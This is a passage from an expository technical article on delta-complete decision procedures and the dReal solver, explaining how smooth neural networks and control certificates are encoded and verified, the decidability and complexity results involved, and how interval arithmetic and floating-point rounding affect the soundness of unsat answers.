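# Delta-decision procedures and the dReal solver for verifying smooth neural networks

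## Smooth neural networks and the questions put to a solver

dReal is a program that decides whether a set of constraints over the real numbers has a solution, up to a small numerical error that the user sets. The constraints may contain polynomials, exponentials, and trigonometric and hyperbolic functions, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, worked out the theory behind it at Carnegie Mellon University, and a group at the same university presented the tool in 2013. Researchers have since used it to prove properties of neural networks, mostly small ones that control physical systems.

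A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix A of weights, adds a vector b of biases and applies an activation function f to every entry of the result, which gives f(Ax + b). In many networks f is the ReLU function, max(0, z), whose graph consists of two straight pieces. A smooth network has a differentiable activation function instead, usually the sigmoid σ or the hyperbolic tangent:

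σ(z) = e^z / (1 + e^z)

tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z))

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1, both in an S-shaped curve.

### From a network to a formula

A solver needs the network as a list of constraints. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual translation, which gives each neuron one variable for its weighted sum and another for its output. The weighted sums become linear equations. A sigmoid neuron with input z and output h becomes (e^z + 1)·h = e^z, and a tanh neuron becomes (e^z + e^(−z))·h = e^z − e^(−z). These equations are equivalent to the functions' definitions as fractions because both denominators are always positive. Together, the equations hold for exactly the combinations of values that the network can produce.

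The property to prove normally concerns all of the infinitely many inputs in some region. Verification by refutation relies on the fact that every input in the region gives a safe output exactly when no input there gives an unsafe one. The solver receives the negated property together with the network's equations and searches for a counterexample, which is an input on which the network fails. If there is none, the property is proved.

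The region is usually a box, a product of intervals with one for each variable. For an image classifier, the box might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most some small amount, and a counterexample is an image in the box that receives a different label from the photograph. Other properties need more than one copy of the network. For example, *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) expresses the property that different inputs always produce different outputs as the absence of a pair x ≠ x′ with N(x) = N(x′).

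A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver handles such formulas by combining a SAT solver with a theory solver. The SAT solver treats each arithmetic constraint as a true-or-false symbol and picks a set of constraints that would satisfy the formula's logical structure. The theory solver then checks whether any numbers meet all the chosen constraints at once. If none do, the SAT solver tries another set, and when no sets remain the answer is "unsat". To prove that an output y stays strictly between −0.01 and 0.31, for example, the solver is given the negation, "y ≤ −0.01 or y ≥ 0.31", and the theory solver has to show that neither half can hold together with the network's equations. In the design that Gao and colleagues analyse, the theory solver searches over intervals.

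### A network with two neurons

The function N(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) on the interval [0, 2] is a complete smooth network, if a tiny one. It has one input, one hidden layer of two tanh neurons with weights 1 and 1/2, no biases, and an output that subtracts one neuron from the other. To prove that N stays below 0.31, one asks a solver for a solution of

0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and h₁ = tanh(x) and h₂ = tanh(x/2) and y = h₁ − h₂ and y ≥ 0.31.

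This case is small enough to settle by hand. Put t = tanh(x/2). The double-angle formula gives tanh(x) = 2t/(1 + t²), and so

N = 2t/(1 + t²) − t = t(1 − t²)/(1 + t²).

As x runs from 0 to 2, t rises from 0 to tanh(1) ≈ 0.762. The derivative of N with respect to t is (1 − 4t² − t⁴)/(1 + t²)², which is positive until t² = √5 − 2, or t ≈ 0.4859, and negative afterwards. N therefore reaches its maximum of about 0.30028 at this t, which corresponds to x = ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)) ≈ 1.061.

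The property "N stays below 0.31" is therefore true, with a margin of about 0.0097. The margin is the distance by which a true property holds at its tightest point. The property "N stays below 0.30" is false by about 0.00028, and its counterexamples run from x ≈ 1.025 to x = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. N(ln 3) is exactly 0.3 because tanh(ln 3) = 4/5 and tanh(½ ln 3) = 1/2.

Testing can easily miss a strip that narrow. Evaluating N at the 21 points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 2 gives a largest value of about 0.29998, at x = 1.1, which is within the 0.30 bound. A finer grid would find a violation, but the tester can't tell from these results how fine the grid has to be.

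### Questions from control theory

A controller's output changes the state of a physical system, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, points out that overestimates of the network's output compound over time when one bounds every state the system could reach. Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates avoid that computation by reducing a claim about all future time to inequalities about single states. A solver can search for violations of these inequalities within a box of states.

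The differential equation ẋ = f(x) describes the system, where x is the state (for a pendulum, its angle and angular speed) and f includes the effect of the controller. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a system that starts there stays there. Shifting the coordinates puts the equilibrium at x = 0.

A Lyapunov function on a region D around the equilibrium is a differentiable function V with

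- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D,
- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x in D.

The product ∇V(x)·f(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves through x. V thus resembles an energy that the system keeps losing, and a system that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays near it and converges to it.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. It can seldom be computed exactly, but a Lyapunov function gives a safe underestimate. If the set of states with V(x) ≤ c is bounded and lies inside D, every trajectory that starts in the set converges, since V can never rise above c.

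A barrier certificate concerns safety, and the system need not settle anywhere. Given a set X₀ of initial states and a set Xᵤ of unsafe ones, it is a differentiable function B with

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀,
- B(x) > 0 for every x in Xᵤ,
- ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The system would have to cross the surface B = 0 from negative to positive to become unsafe, but B is decreasing at every point of that surface, so it cannot cross. Some versions require B to decrease on a larger set, a condition that is easier to check but harder to satisfy.

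The one-dimensional system ẋ = x + u illustrates all of this. With u = 0, any nonzero state moves away from zero. If the controller is a single tanh neuron, u = −2 tanh(x), then f(x) = x − 2 tanh(x), and V(x) = x² changes at the rate 2x(x − 2 tanh(x)). This rate is negative for every nonzero x between about −1.915 and 1.915. Outside that range, the controller is too weak to bring the state back, because its output never exceeds 2 in size. The region of attraction is this open interval, and choosing c = 3.6 certifies most of it, all x with |x| ≤ 1.897. For safety, let the system start in [−1, 1] and let the unsafe set be |x| ≥ 1.8. The function B(x) = x² − 2.25 is then a barrier certificate because it is negative on the starting interval, positive on the unsafe set, and decreasing at a rate of about 0.93 at x = ±1.5, where it is zero.

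To refute a candidate Lyapunov function V, the solver searches for a nonzero x in D where V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0. In studies of neural certificates, V is a network, often with tanh neurons. Its gradient multiplies the terms of f, so the same constraint contains both exponentials and products. V and its rate of change both shrink to zero at the equilibrium, so these inequalities have no margin there.

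### Why exact answers are hard to get

Isac and colleagues call a verifier sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it always terminates. A verifier for ReLU networks can be both. Each neuron is on one of its two linear pieces, so a solver can go through the combinations and check the linear constraints in each. This search always terminates, although the problem is NP-complete and every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

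Nonlinear constraints are harder, and how much harder depends on the functions involved. For polynomials, Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every formula built from real variables, addition, multiplication and comparison, but the running times are prohibitive. No tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time of Tarski's procedure, and Bollig gives doubly exponential time for later procedures.

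Adding sine makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly on all formulas. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, formulas with sine and unbounded variables can express any polynomial equation over the integers, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a solution.

The exponential function, which smooth networks need, lies between these cases, and nobody knows on which side. Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and exp is decidable, and the question has been open since the 1950s. An algorithm for it would also verify sigmoid and tanh networks, by the translation above. Isac and colleagues prove a converse as well: a sound and complete verifier for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and one further activation, NLReLU(x) = ln(max(0, x) + 1), would answer Tarski's question. The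 proof recovers the logarithm from the activations. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = [ln x − ln(1 − x)] − [ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)] + ln(1 + x) = ln x,

and with logarithms a formula can express products, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b.

The proof needs NLReLU, which few networks use, so verifying plain sigmoid and tanh networks with linear specifications may be easier than Tarski's problem. This gap matters less in control, where the formulas contain products anyway. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) notes that sigmoid and exp are each definable from the other over the reals. Exp can be written in terms of sigmoid as e^x = σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)). The difficulty remains even when exponents are small. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that deciding the theory with only exp(1/(1 + x²)), whose exponent never exceeds 1, would settle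 Tarski's problem.

There are partial positive results. *Verisig* (2018), which presents a method for checking systems with neural controllers, proves that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. The conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is roughly that exponentials satisfy no algebraic relations beyond the obvious ones. For networks with a single hidden layer, *Verisig* needs only mild assumptions on the parameters. The two-neuron network N has one hidden layer, and the substitution t = tanh(x/2) turned both neurons into rational functions of t because their weights, 1 and 1/2, are whole-number multiples of 1/2. The substitution would fail with a second hidden layer, which would put tanh inside tanh.

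Exact answers are hard to compute because of ties, where the two numbers being compared are equal. For example, a program that tests whether N(ln 3) is greater than 0.3 by computing more and more digits gets 0.3000… and can never stop, because a difference might still appear in the next digit. Here algebra shows that the two numbers are equal, but for deeper networks no known method is certain to find such an argument whenever there is a tie. Without one, the program can never safely stop. If the question were whether N(ln 3) is greater than 0.31, two correct digits would be enough.

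dReal does not try to resolve ties. Its user sets a positive tolerance δ, and the solver either proves that the original formula has no solution or reports that a relaxed formula has one, in which f = 0 has become |f| ≤ δ. The tolerance changes the theoretical position of smooth networks a good deal. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a related problem, with a tolerance on the network's output, and prove it NP-complete for tanh and sigmoid. That is the class of exact ReLU verification, and the hardness persists in networks only six neurons wide.

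## Satisfiability up to a numerical perturbation, and why it is decidable

A program that can only approximate a number a can always establish at least one of a > 0 and a < δ, even when it cannot rule out a = 0. It computes a to within δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, then a is at least δ/4 and hence positive. Otherwise, a is less than 3δ/4. When a lies strictly between 0 and δ, both inequalities hold and the program may report either one. The theory behind dReal extends this idea to formulas with variables.

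### The formula and its weakening

Gao and colleagues start from bounded existential formulas, which have the form

∃x₁ ∈ I₁ … ∃xₙ ∈ Iₙ: ψ(x₁, …, xₙ).

Each I is a bounded open or closed interval with rational endpoints. The formula ψ joins comparisons such as f(x) = 0, f(x) ≥ 0 or f(x) ≠ 0 with "and" and "or". Every function in ψ must be defined everywhere on the box, including its edges, so 1/x is not allowed on the interval from 0 to 1.

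A few rewriting steps bring any such formula into a standard form that contains only equations. The comparison g ≠ 0 becomes "g < 0 or g > 0", and a change of sign turns < and ≤ into > and ≥. Then g ≥ 0 becomes g − v = 0, where v is a new variable that ranges over [0, m] and m is any number above the largest value of g on the box. This v is a slack variable: it takes up the amount by which g exceeds zero. For the strict inequality g > 0, its interval is (0, m]. The result is a conjunction of disjunctions,

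(f₁₁ = 0 or f₁₂ = 0 or …) and (f₂₁ = 0 or f₂₂ = 0 or …) and …

The two-neuron network N(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) violates the property N(x) < 0.31 on [0, 2] exactly when the equation N(x) − 0.31 − v = 0 has a solution with x in [0, 2] and v in [0, 1]. The equation uses tanh directly, without separate variables for the neurons.

The δ-weakening of a formula in standard form replaces every equation f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ and leaves the intervals unchanged. It has a solution exactly when we can choose a constant c for each equation, with |c| ≤ δ, so that replacing every f = 0 with f = c gives a formula that has a solution. Since all the constants may be zero, every solution of the original formula also solves the weakening.

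In the example, |N(x) − 0.31 − v| ≤ δ has a solution exactly when N(x) ≥ 0.31 − δ for some x in the interval. Likewise, weakening any inequality g ≥ 0 amounts to replacing it with g ≥ −δ. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) defines the weakening this way directly, without slack variables.

The δ-SMT problem takes a formula φ and a positive rational number δ and requires one of two answers:

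- unsat: φ has no solution.
- δ-sat: the δ-weakening of φ has a solution.

These conditions overlap when φ has no solution but its weakening does, and the definition then permits either answer. The largest value of N is about 0.30028, which gives the following cases.

| Formula, for x in [0, 2] | δ | Has a solution? | Does the weakening? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(x) ≥ 0.30 | 0.001 | yes | yes | δ-sat |
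| N(x) ≥ 0.31 | 0.001 | no | no | unsat |
| N(x) ≥ 0.31 | 0.01 | no | yes | unsat or δ-sat |

An algorithm is δ-complete if it always stops and returns an answer that is correct in this sense. Two δ-complete solvers can therefore give opposite answers to the same input without either having a bug. The definition also doesn't require a particular method. dReal searches over intervals, whereas *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints* (2021) proves δ-completeness, again for bounded problems, for a calculus that replaces nonlinear functions with linear approximations step by step.

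### Functions that a machine can approximate

The decidability proof covers all functions that are computable in the sense of computable analysis, also known as Type 2 computability. This theory represents a real number a as a sequence of rational numbers whose i-th member lies within 2^(−i) of a. A function f is computable if some machine, given a number i and such sequences for the inputs x, outputs a rational number within 2^(−i) of f(x). The machine may read any finite number of members of the input sequences before it outputs the result.

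It follows that computable functions are continuous. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 is not computable, because no finite number of approximations to x = 0 shows which side of the jump x is on. Polynomials, exp, sin, absolute value, minimum and maximum are computable, and so are compositions of them, including sigmoid, tanh and ReLU. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) adds square roots, logarithms and the solutions of differential equations whose right-hand side is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state.

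The proof uses a modulus of continuity for each of these functions. This is a function m on the natural numbers such that any two inputs in the box less than 2^(−m(i)) apart give outputs less than 2^(−i) apart. Every computable function on a closed, bounded box has a computable modulus, so an algorithm can work out in advance how finely it has to sample the box. The tester in the 21-point experiment on N lacked this information.

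### The grid proof

Let φ be a formula in standard form and δ a positive rational number. The procedure of Gao and colleagues has four steps.

1. Rescale the variables so that each runs over [0, 1], and write g for the functions f after rescaling.
2. Use the moduli of continuity to find a spacing ε = 2^(−e) such that every g changes by less than δ/4 between any two points less than ε apart. Distance here means the largest difference in any coordinate.
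3. Lay a grid over the box, with coordinates 0, ε, 2ε, …, 1 along each axis. Every point of the box is then less than ε away from some grid point.
4. At each grid point, compute every g to within δ/8, and count the equation g = 0 as passed if the computed value is below δ/2 in size. The grid point passes if every disjunction contains at least one equation that passes.

If some grid point passes, each disjunction contains an equation whose computed value there is below δ/2, so its true value is below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8. This is less than δ, so the grid point solves the weakening and the procedure returns δ-sat. If some of the intervals are open, the grid point may lie on an edge that does not belong to the box. In that case, a nearby point inside the box solves the weakening, because the functions are continuous and 5δ/8 is strictly less than δ.

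Suppose no grid point passes. Every grid point has a disjunction in which all computed values are at least δ/2 in absolute value, so all true values are at least 3δ/8 in absolute value. Any point x of the box is less than ε away from some grid point. Each g changes by less than δ/4 between the two points, so every |g(x)| in that grid point's disjunction is larger than 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8, and none of the disjunction's equations holds at x. Since x was arbitrary, φ has no solution, and the procedure returns unsat.

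The fractions of δ have to satisfy only two conditions. The threshold, δ/2, must exceed the sum of the sampling and evaluation errors, 3δ/8, and the threshold plus the evaluation error must be less than δ. Neither condition can hold when δ is zero.

Suppose the formula is a single equation g = 0, and let μ be the smallest value of |g| on the box. The argument also shows that the procedure must return unsat if μ is at least 5δ/8 and δ-sat if μ is below δ/8. In between, the answer depends on the position of the grid and the evaluation errors.

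### The proof applied to the two-neuron network

With x = 2s, the function for the bound 0.31 is g(s, v) = N(2s) − 0.31 − v. The slope of N on [0, 2] is at most 1/2 in absolute value, so changing s by less than ε changes N(2s) by less than ε. Changing v by less than ε as well changes g by less than 2ε in total, so the spacing must satisfy 2ε ≤ δ/4.

For δ = 0.01, the largest power of two that qualifies is ε = 1/1024, which gives a grid of 1025 × 1025 = 1,050,625 points. At each point the procedure computes g to within 0.00125 and compares the absolute value of the result with 0.005. Since N never exceeds 0.3003 and v is never negative, g is at most −0.0097 everywhere. All computed values are therefore larger than 0.0084 in absolute value, so no grid point passes and the answer is unsat. This is the case in the table where δ-sat would also have been correct.

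If the bound is 0.30 instead, g is about 0.0003 at the grid point with v = 0 nearest to the peak of N at x ≈ 1.061. This point passes, so the answer is δ-sat. The procedure could also stop at x = 1 and v = 0, where g is about −0.0005. That point satisfies only the weakened formula, because N(1) ≈ 0.2995 is below the bound.

With δ = 0.02 and the bound 0.31, the answer in the overlap can depend on evaluation error. The threshold is now 0.01 and the permitted error is 0.0025. Near the peak, g is about 0.0097 in size, so the computed value may fall anywhere between 0.0072 and 0.0122. An accurate program returns δ-sat and one whose errors all push the values upwards returns unsat, and both answers are correct.

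This procedure is probably impractical, since it needs a million evaluations for a network with two neurons. If x, the two neurons, the output and the slack each had their own variable, a grid with the same spacing would have about 10¹⁵ points. dReal's search instead discards large boxes at once and subdivides only where it has to.

### Formulas with any pattern of quantifiers

Some questions do not fit the existential form. For example, asking whether some choice of parameters makes a function satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at every state in a region requires "there exists" followed by "for all". *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) proves decidability up to δ for any pattern of quantifiers, provided each ranges over a bounded interval.

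Their formulas use only the comparisons t > 0 and t ≥ 0, with t = 0 written as −|t| ≥ 0. The δ-weakening of a formula replaces the 0 in each comparison with −δ. The δ-strengthening replaces it with δ, which makes the formula harder to satisfy. Given φ, the algorithm returns either that φ is true or that its δ-strengthening is false. Negating the δ-strengthening of φ gives the δ-weakening of ¬φ, so running the algorithm on ¬φ gives the other pair of answers, that φ is false or that its δ-weakening is true.

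The proof turns the whole formula into one number, α(φ), by the following rules:

- a comparison t > 0 or t ≥ 0 becomes the term t,
- "and" becomes the minimum and "or" the maximum of the two parts,
- "for all x in I" becomes the minimum over I, and "there exists x in I" the maximum over I.

Minimising or maximising a computable function over a bounded interval gives another computable function, so a machine can approximate α(φ). If α(φ) is positive, φ is true. If α(φ) is less than δ, the strengthening is false. The procedure then chooses between these two answers by comparing an approximation of α(φ) with about δ/2, as at the start of this section.

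The property "N stays below 0.31" can be written as "for all x in [0, 2], 0.31 − N(x) > 0". Its α is the minimum of 0.31 − N(x) over that interval, which is the property's margin of about 0.0097. The number α extends this margin to formulas with several comparisons and quantifiers, and it is negative for formulas that fail by a nonzero amount.

### How hard the problem is

The grid has exponentially many points, but each coordinate takes only e binary digits to write down. For functions such as polynomials, exp and sin, e grows only polynomially with the length of the formula and the number of digits of δ, and evaluating the functions at a grid point takes polynomial time. Checking a guessed grid point therefore takes polynomial time, so the δ-SMT problem for these functions is in NP.

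It is also NP-complete, so every problem in NP reduces to it. The reduction in Gao and colleagues' companion paper encodes a Boolean variable as a number x in [−2, 2], with x > 0 for true and x < −1 for false. The weakened ranges, x > −δ and x < −1 + δ, stay apart if δ is below 1/2. The weakened formula then has a solution exactly when the Boolean formula does, so the two permitted answers never overlap.

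If the formula contains solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it is probably larger than NP. Akitoshi Kawamura had shown that computing the solution of one such equation can already be PSPACE-complete, so searching for a satisfying point does not add to the difficulty. Without differential equations, each alternating block of quantifiers raises the problem by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. For example, a formula with "there exists" followed by "for all" over functions like exp and sin belongs to the second level. With differential equations, the problem remains in PSPACE for every pattern of quantifiers.

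These results hold for classes of formulas that Gao and colleagues call uniformly bounded. In such a class, all variables range within one fixed interval, and all functions f come from one fixed finite set that already includes any compositions. Without this condition, evaluating nested functions could itself take exponential time. For example, starting from 2 and squaring k times gives a number with about 2^k binary digits.

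The condition matters for neural networks because a network written as one nested term gets more deeply nested with every layer. We can choose a set of functions large enough to cover any fixed collection of networks, but the theorem does not cover networks of unlimited depth in this form. Giving each neuron its own variable removes the nesting, and the tolerance then applies to each neuron's equation instead of only to the output.

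In the 2013 talk *SMT Solving for Nonlinear Theories over the Reals*, Clarke argues that NP-completeness is not bad news, since modern solvers often handle NP-complete problems in practice. That is fair as a comparison with undecidability, though small tolerances can still require a lot of computation. Halving δ adds only one binary digit to each coordinate of a guessed point, but it roughly doubles the number of grid points along every axis, which makes a grid in ten variables about a thousand times larger.

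### Why the variables need bounds

The grid proof fails when a variable is unbounded, because the grid would be infinite and a single spacing may not work for the entire line. For example, x² gets steeper without limit, so with any spacing, its values at neighbouring grid points differ by more than δ/4 far enough from zero.

Without bounds on the variables, the δ-SMT problem is undecidable, at least when formulas may use any computable function. Gao and colleagues show this using the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. In essence, let a = 2^(−T) if the program stops after T steps and a = 0 if it runs forever. The number a is computable, because running the program for i steps determines a to within 2^(−i). The formula "there exists x with a·x = 1" is true exactly when the program stops. Relaxing the equation by a tolerance below 1 does not change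 this, because a·x is always 0 if the program runs forever. An algorithm for the unbounded δ-SMT problem would therefore solve the halting problem.

The argument fails if we require x ≤ u. Solving the equation requires x = 2^T, so we only need to know whether the program stops within about log₂(u) steps, and we can find out by running it for that long.

The construction depends on specially made constants. For formulas built from addition, multiplication and sine alone, the paper left open whether formulas with a safety margin are still undecidable when their variables are unbounded, and whether exact truth is undecidable when the variables are bounded. It describes undecidability as plausible in both cases. For network verification, the bounds are a minor restriction, since the input box also limits the ranges of all neurons.

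### Robust formulas and procedures that may never stop

Another way to handle ties is to require exact answers and accept that the procedure runs forever on borderline formulas. *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski, 2013) traces the idea to a 1999 paper by Martin Fränzle on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. In 2002, Stefan Ratschan applied it to formulas over the real numbers in work on how perturbations affect their truth.

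Ratschan, in *Efficient Solving of Quantified Inequality Constraints over the Real Numbers*, calls a formula stable if small changes to its constants do not change its truth value. For example, "for all x, x² + 1 ≥ 0" is stable, while "for all x, x² ≥ 0" is true but not stable, because replacing 0 by any positive number makes it false. His algorithm shrinks and splits boxes, works on the formula and its negation together, and terminates on every stable formula.

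Ratschan's algorithm accepts only inequalities, so the user has to write f = 0 as |f| ≤ ε for some small positive ε. If the algorithm stops, it finds the exact truth value of this changed formula. dReal's weakening is similar, but the user keeps the original formula, and the tolerance affects only what the answer δ-sat means.

Franek and colleagues handle equations without relaxing them. Their notion of robustness is also broader, because it allows any small continuous change to each function in the formula as well as changes to constants. The formula "there exists x in [−1, 1] with sin(x) = 0" is robust because the sine changes sign on the interval, and a slightly perturbed sine still does. "There exists x in [1, 2] with sin(x) = 1" is true but not robust, because the sine only touches 1 and lowering it slightly removes the solution. *Satisfiability of Non-Linear Transcendental Arithmetic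 as a Certificate Search Problem* (2023) gives a simpler pair of examples: x³ = 0 is robust and x² = 0 is not.

A quasi-decision procedure never returns a wrong answer and stops on every robust formula. To prove that an equation has a solution, the procedure of Franek and colleagues computes the topological degree, an integer that generalises the change of sign to several equations in several variables. A nonzero degree on a box guarantees a solution inside. The procedure repeatedly halves a precision parameter until the answer is definite, so it runs forever on a formula that is not robust. Franek and colleagues present it as a proof device and do not claim that it is efficient.

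In each system that contains equations, the method requires at least as many equations as existentially quantified variables. The usual translation of a neural network has fewer equations than variables, and the difference is the number of inputs. For N, it has three equations and the four variables x, h₁, h₂ and y. Substituting the equations into each other leaves "there exists x in [0, 2] with N(x) − 0.31 ≥ 0", which the method covers because it has no equations. The restriction cannot just be dropped, because Franek and colleagues prove that no quasi-decision procedure exists for arbitrary numbers of equations and variables if it may access the functions only through interval approximations.

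This result differs considerably from that of Gao and colleagues on equations, although they described an earlier version of it as essentially the same as theirs for existential formulas. In their system, the formula "there exists x in [−10, 10] with x = 0" becomes −|x| ≥ 0, and every strengthening of that inequality is false. Their algorithm can therefore never report the formula as true, however small δ is, whereas checking that x changes sign on the interval proves it immediately.

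Their paper also uses "robust" in another sense. They call a formula δ-robust if it is true or if its δ-weakening is false, so every true formula is δ-robust, including the one with sin(x) = 1. For a δ-robust formula, unsat means false and δ-sat means true. However, no algorithm can test for δ-robustness wherever exact truth is undecidable, because such a test would decide exact truth. A formula that fails the test must be false, and the δ-complete algorithm finds the exact truth value of any formula that passes.

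For formulas made of inequalities, a user can get exact answers in nearly all cases by running the algorithm on the formula and on its negation with smaller and smaller δ. Franek and colleagues point out that this gives a quasi-decision procedure whenever the class of formulas is closed under negation. "N reaches 0.31" has α ≈ −0.0097, so the algorithm returns the exact answer "false" by the time δ is below 0.0097. "N reaches 0.30" has α ≈ 0.00028, so it may not return the exact answer "true" until δ is below 0.00028.

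The process runs forever only if α is exactly zero. Franek and colleagues expect such formulas to be common among mathematical theorems but rare in engineering, where designs have to withstand small disturbances. Lyapunov conditions are an exception in engineering because they have no margin at the equilibrium, however well the controller works.

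## Interval arithmetic with outward rounding

dReal avoids the grid procedure's million evaluations by evaluating functions on whole boxes instead of single points. One evaluation returns an interval containing every value that the function takes on the box, and if the constraint fails throughout that interval, the solver can discard the box.

### Interval operations and containment

The basic operations on intervals are

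[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

Division by [c, d] is multiplication by [1/d, 1/c] if [c, d] does not contain zero. An increasing function needs to be evaluated only at the endpoints, so tanh([a, b]) = [tanh(a), tanh(b)].

An interval extension of a function f is a function F on boxes such that F(B) contains f(x) for every x in the box B. The natural interval extension replaces each operation in the formula for f with its interval version. Each interval operation returns an interval containing every result its inputs allow, so the true value stays inside the interval at every step.

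The soundness of unsat answers depends on this containment property. If F(B) does not contain zero, f(x) = 0 has no solution in B. For example, when x is in [1.7, 2] and y is in [1, 2], y − x² lies in [1, 2] − [2.89, 4] = [−3, −0.89], so y = x² has no solution there. However, F(B) may contain zero even when f has no zero in B.

### The dependency problem

For x in [0, 1], the natural extension of x − x gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], although x − x is always zero. The subtraction rule treats the two occurrences of x as independent, so the result includes the difference between any two numbers in [0, 1]. This source of overestimates is called the dependency problem.

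The network N(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) contains x twice. On [0, 2] the first neuron lies in [0, 0.964] and the second in [0, 0.762], so the natural extension gives about [−0.762, 0.964]. To reach the upper end, x would have to be 2 in the first neuron and 0 in the second. The true range is about [0, 0.300], but the natural extension is too wide to rule out N(x) ≥ 0.31.

Smaller boxes give tighter results. On [1.06, 1.07], which contains the peak of N, the extension is about [0.2965, 0.3041], and the solver can discard the box. Near the peak, the upper end is too high by about 0.38 times the width of the box, so the solver can discard any box there that is narrower than about 0.025. The overestimate is harder to control in larger networks because it grows from layer to layer and with the number of inputs.

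The result also depends on how we write the function. With t = tanh(x/2), N equals t(1 − t²)/(1 + t²), and the natural extension of this expression for x in [0, 2] is about [0, 0.762]. Gao, Kong and Clarke use derivatives instead in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (2014). By the mean value theorem, N(x) lies in N(a) + N′(B)·(B − a) for any point a of the box B, where N′(B) is an interval containing the derivative. On [1.06, 1.07], with a = 1.06, the derivative lies in [−0.0055, 0.0024] and N in [0.30022, 0.30031], an interval about a hundred times narrower than the natural extension. On large boxes, the derivative method can give a wider interval than the natural extension. For x₁² + x₂² with both variables in [0, 1], it gives [0, 4] with a = (0, 0), whereas the natural extension gives the exact range, [0, 2].

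### Rounding outward

Computers store a limited number of digits, and rounding can move an interval's endpoint past a true value. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal places and checks whether "x = 1/3 and 3x = 1" has a solution. If it rounds 1/3 to 0.333, it gets 3x = 0.999 and wrongly reports no solution. Outward rounding rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The machine then stores x as [0.333, 0.334] and computes 3x as [0.999, 1.002], which contains 1. This makes the intervals slightly wider but keeps every solution inside them.

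The IEEE 754 floating-point standard makes outward rounding straightforward for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, because a processor that follows it returns the exact result rounded in the direction the program chose. According to GNU's *Rounding Control*, C has four modes, which round down, up, towards zero or to the nearest number, and switching between them can be slow. An interval library can avoid most of the switching by staying in upward mode and computing the lower end of [a, b] + [c, d] as −((−a) + (−c)).

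Exp and tanh need more care because IEEE 754 only recommends these functions and the 1999 C standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation, as Manino, Farias and colleagues explain in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). They are also harder to round correctly. Since e^x is irrational for every nonzero floating-point x, a library has to approximate it, and when the true value is extremely close to a floating-point number, finding out which side it is on takes many extra digits.

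According to the manual for version 2.30, the GNU C Library does not aim for correct rounding except in a few functions such as the square root. The newer LLVM C library aims for it in all rounding modes, and Park, Kim and Nagarakatte (2025) describe a way to generate correctly rounded functions for formats of up to 32 bits.

Older math libraries could return badly wrong results in any rounding mode except round-to-nearest. *Linux and floating-point* (2011), a post by the developers of the program-analysis tool Frama-C, shows a Linux machine returning −2.76 for sin(−3) in upward mode, instead of about −0.141. *std::sin produces wrong results when rounding mode set* (Hopp, 2013) reports wrong sines from version 2.15 of the GNU C Library. While building dReal, Gao and colleagues got a value above 10⁵³ for sin(−2.437592) from a variant of the same library shipped with Ubuntu 12.10.

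The smaller of these errors is more dangerous. An upper bound of −2.76 excludes the true value of the sine, −0.141, so a solver could discard a box that contains a solution. An upper bound of 10⁵³ makes the interval useless, but the interval still contains the true value. A safer library computes an approximation with a proven maximum error and widens the interval by that error on both sides.

### What an unsat answer rests on

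dReal's older project page describes an unsat result as exact and free of numerical approximation. This is true of what the answer means, but the solver reaches it through floating-point calculations.

dReal takes its interval arithmetic from Ibex, a C++ library for solving constraints over the real numbers. dReal's current installation instructions call for version 2.7.4. Ibex in turn relies on another library for the basic operations. According to its Ibex documentation, the build uses either Gaol or Filib, depending on the platform. Ibex's *Installation (Release 2.6)* recommends Gaol and also offers an experimental "direct" option for processors without rounding modes, which it labels non-rigorous. dReal's instructions do not name the interval library, so a user who needs to know has to check how the installed copy of Ibex was built.

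Ibex's developers state that Ibex takes roundoff errors into account. That promise covers only part of what has to work for an unsat answer to be correct:

- The processor has to be in the rounding mode that the interval library expects, and no other code may change the mode during a calculation.
- The function library has to return bounds for exp, tanh and the other functions that contain the true values.
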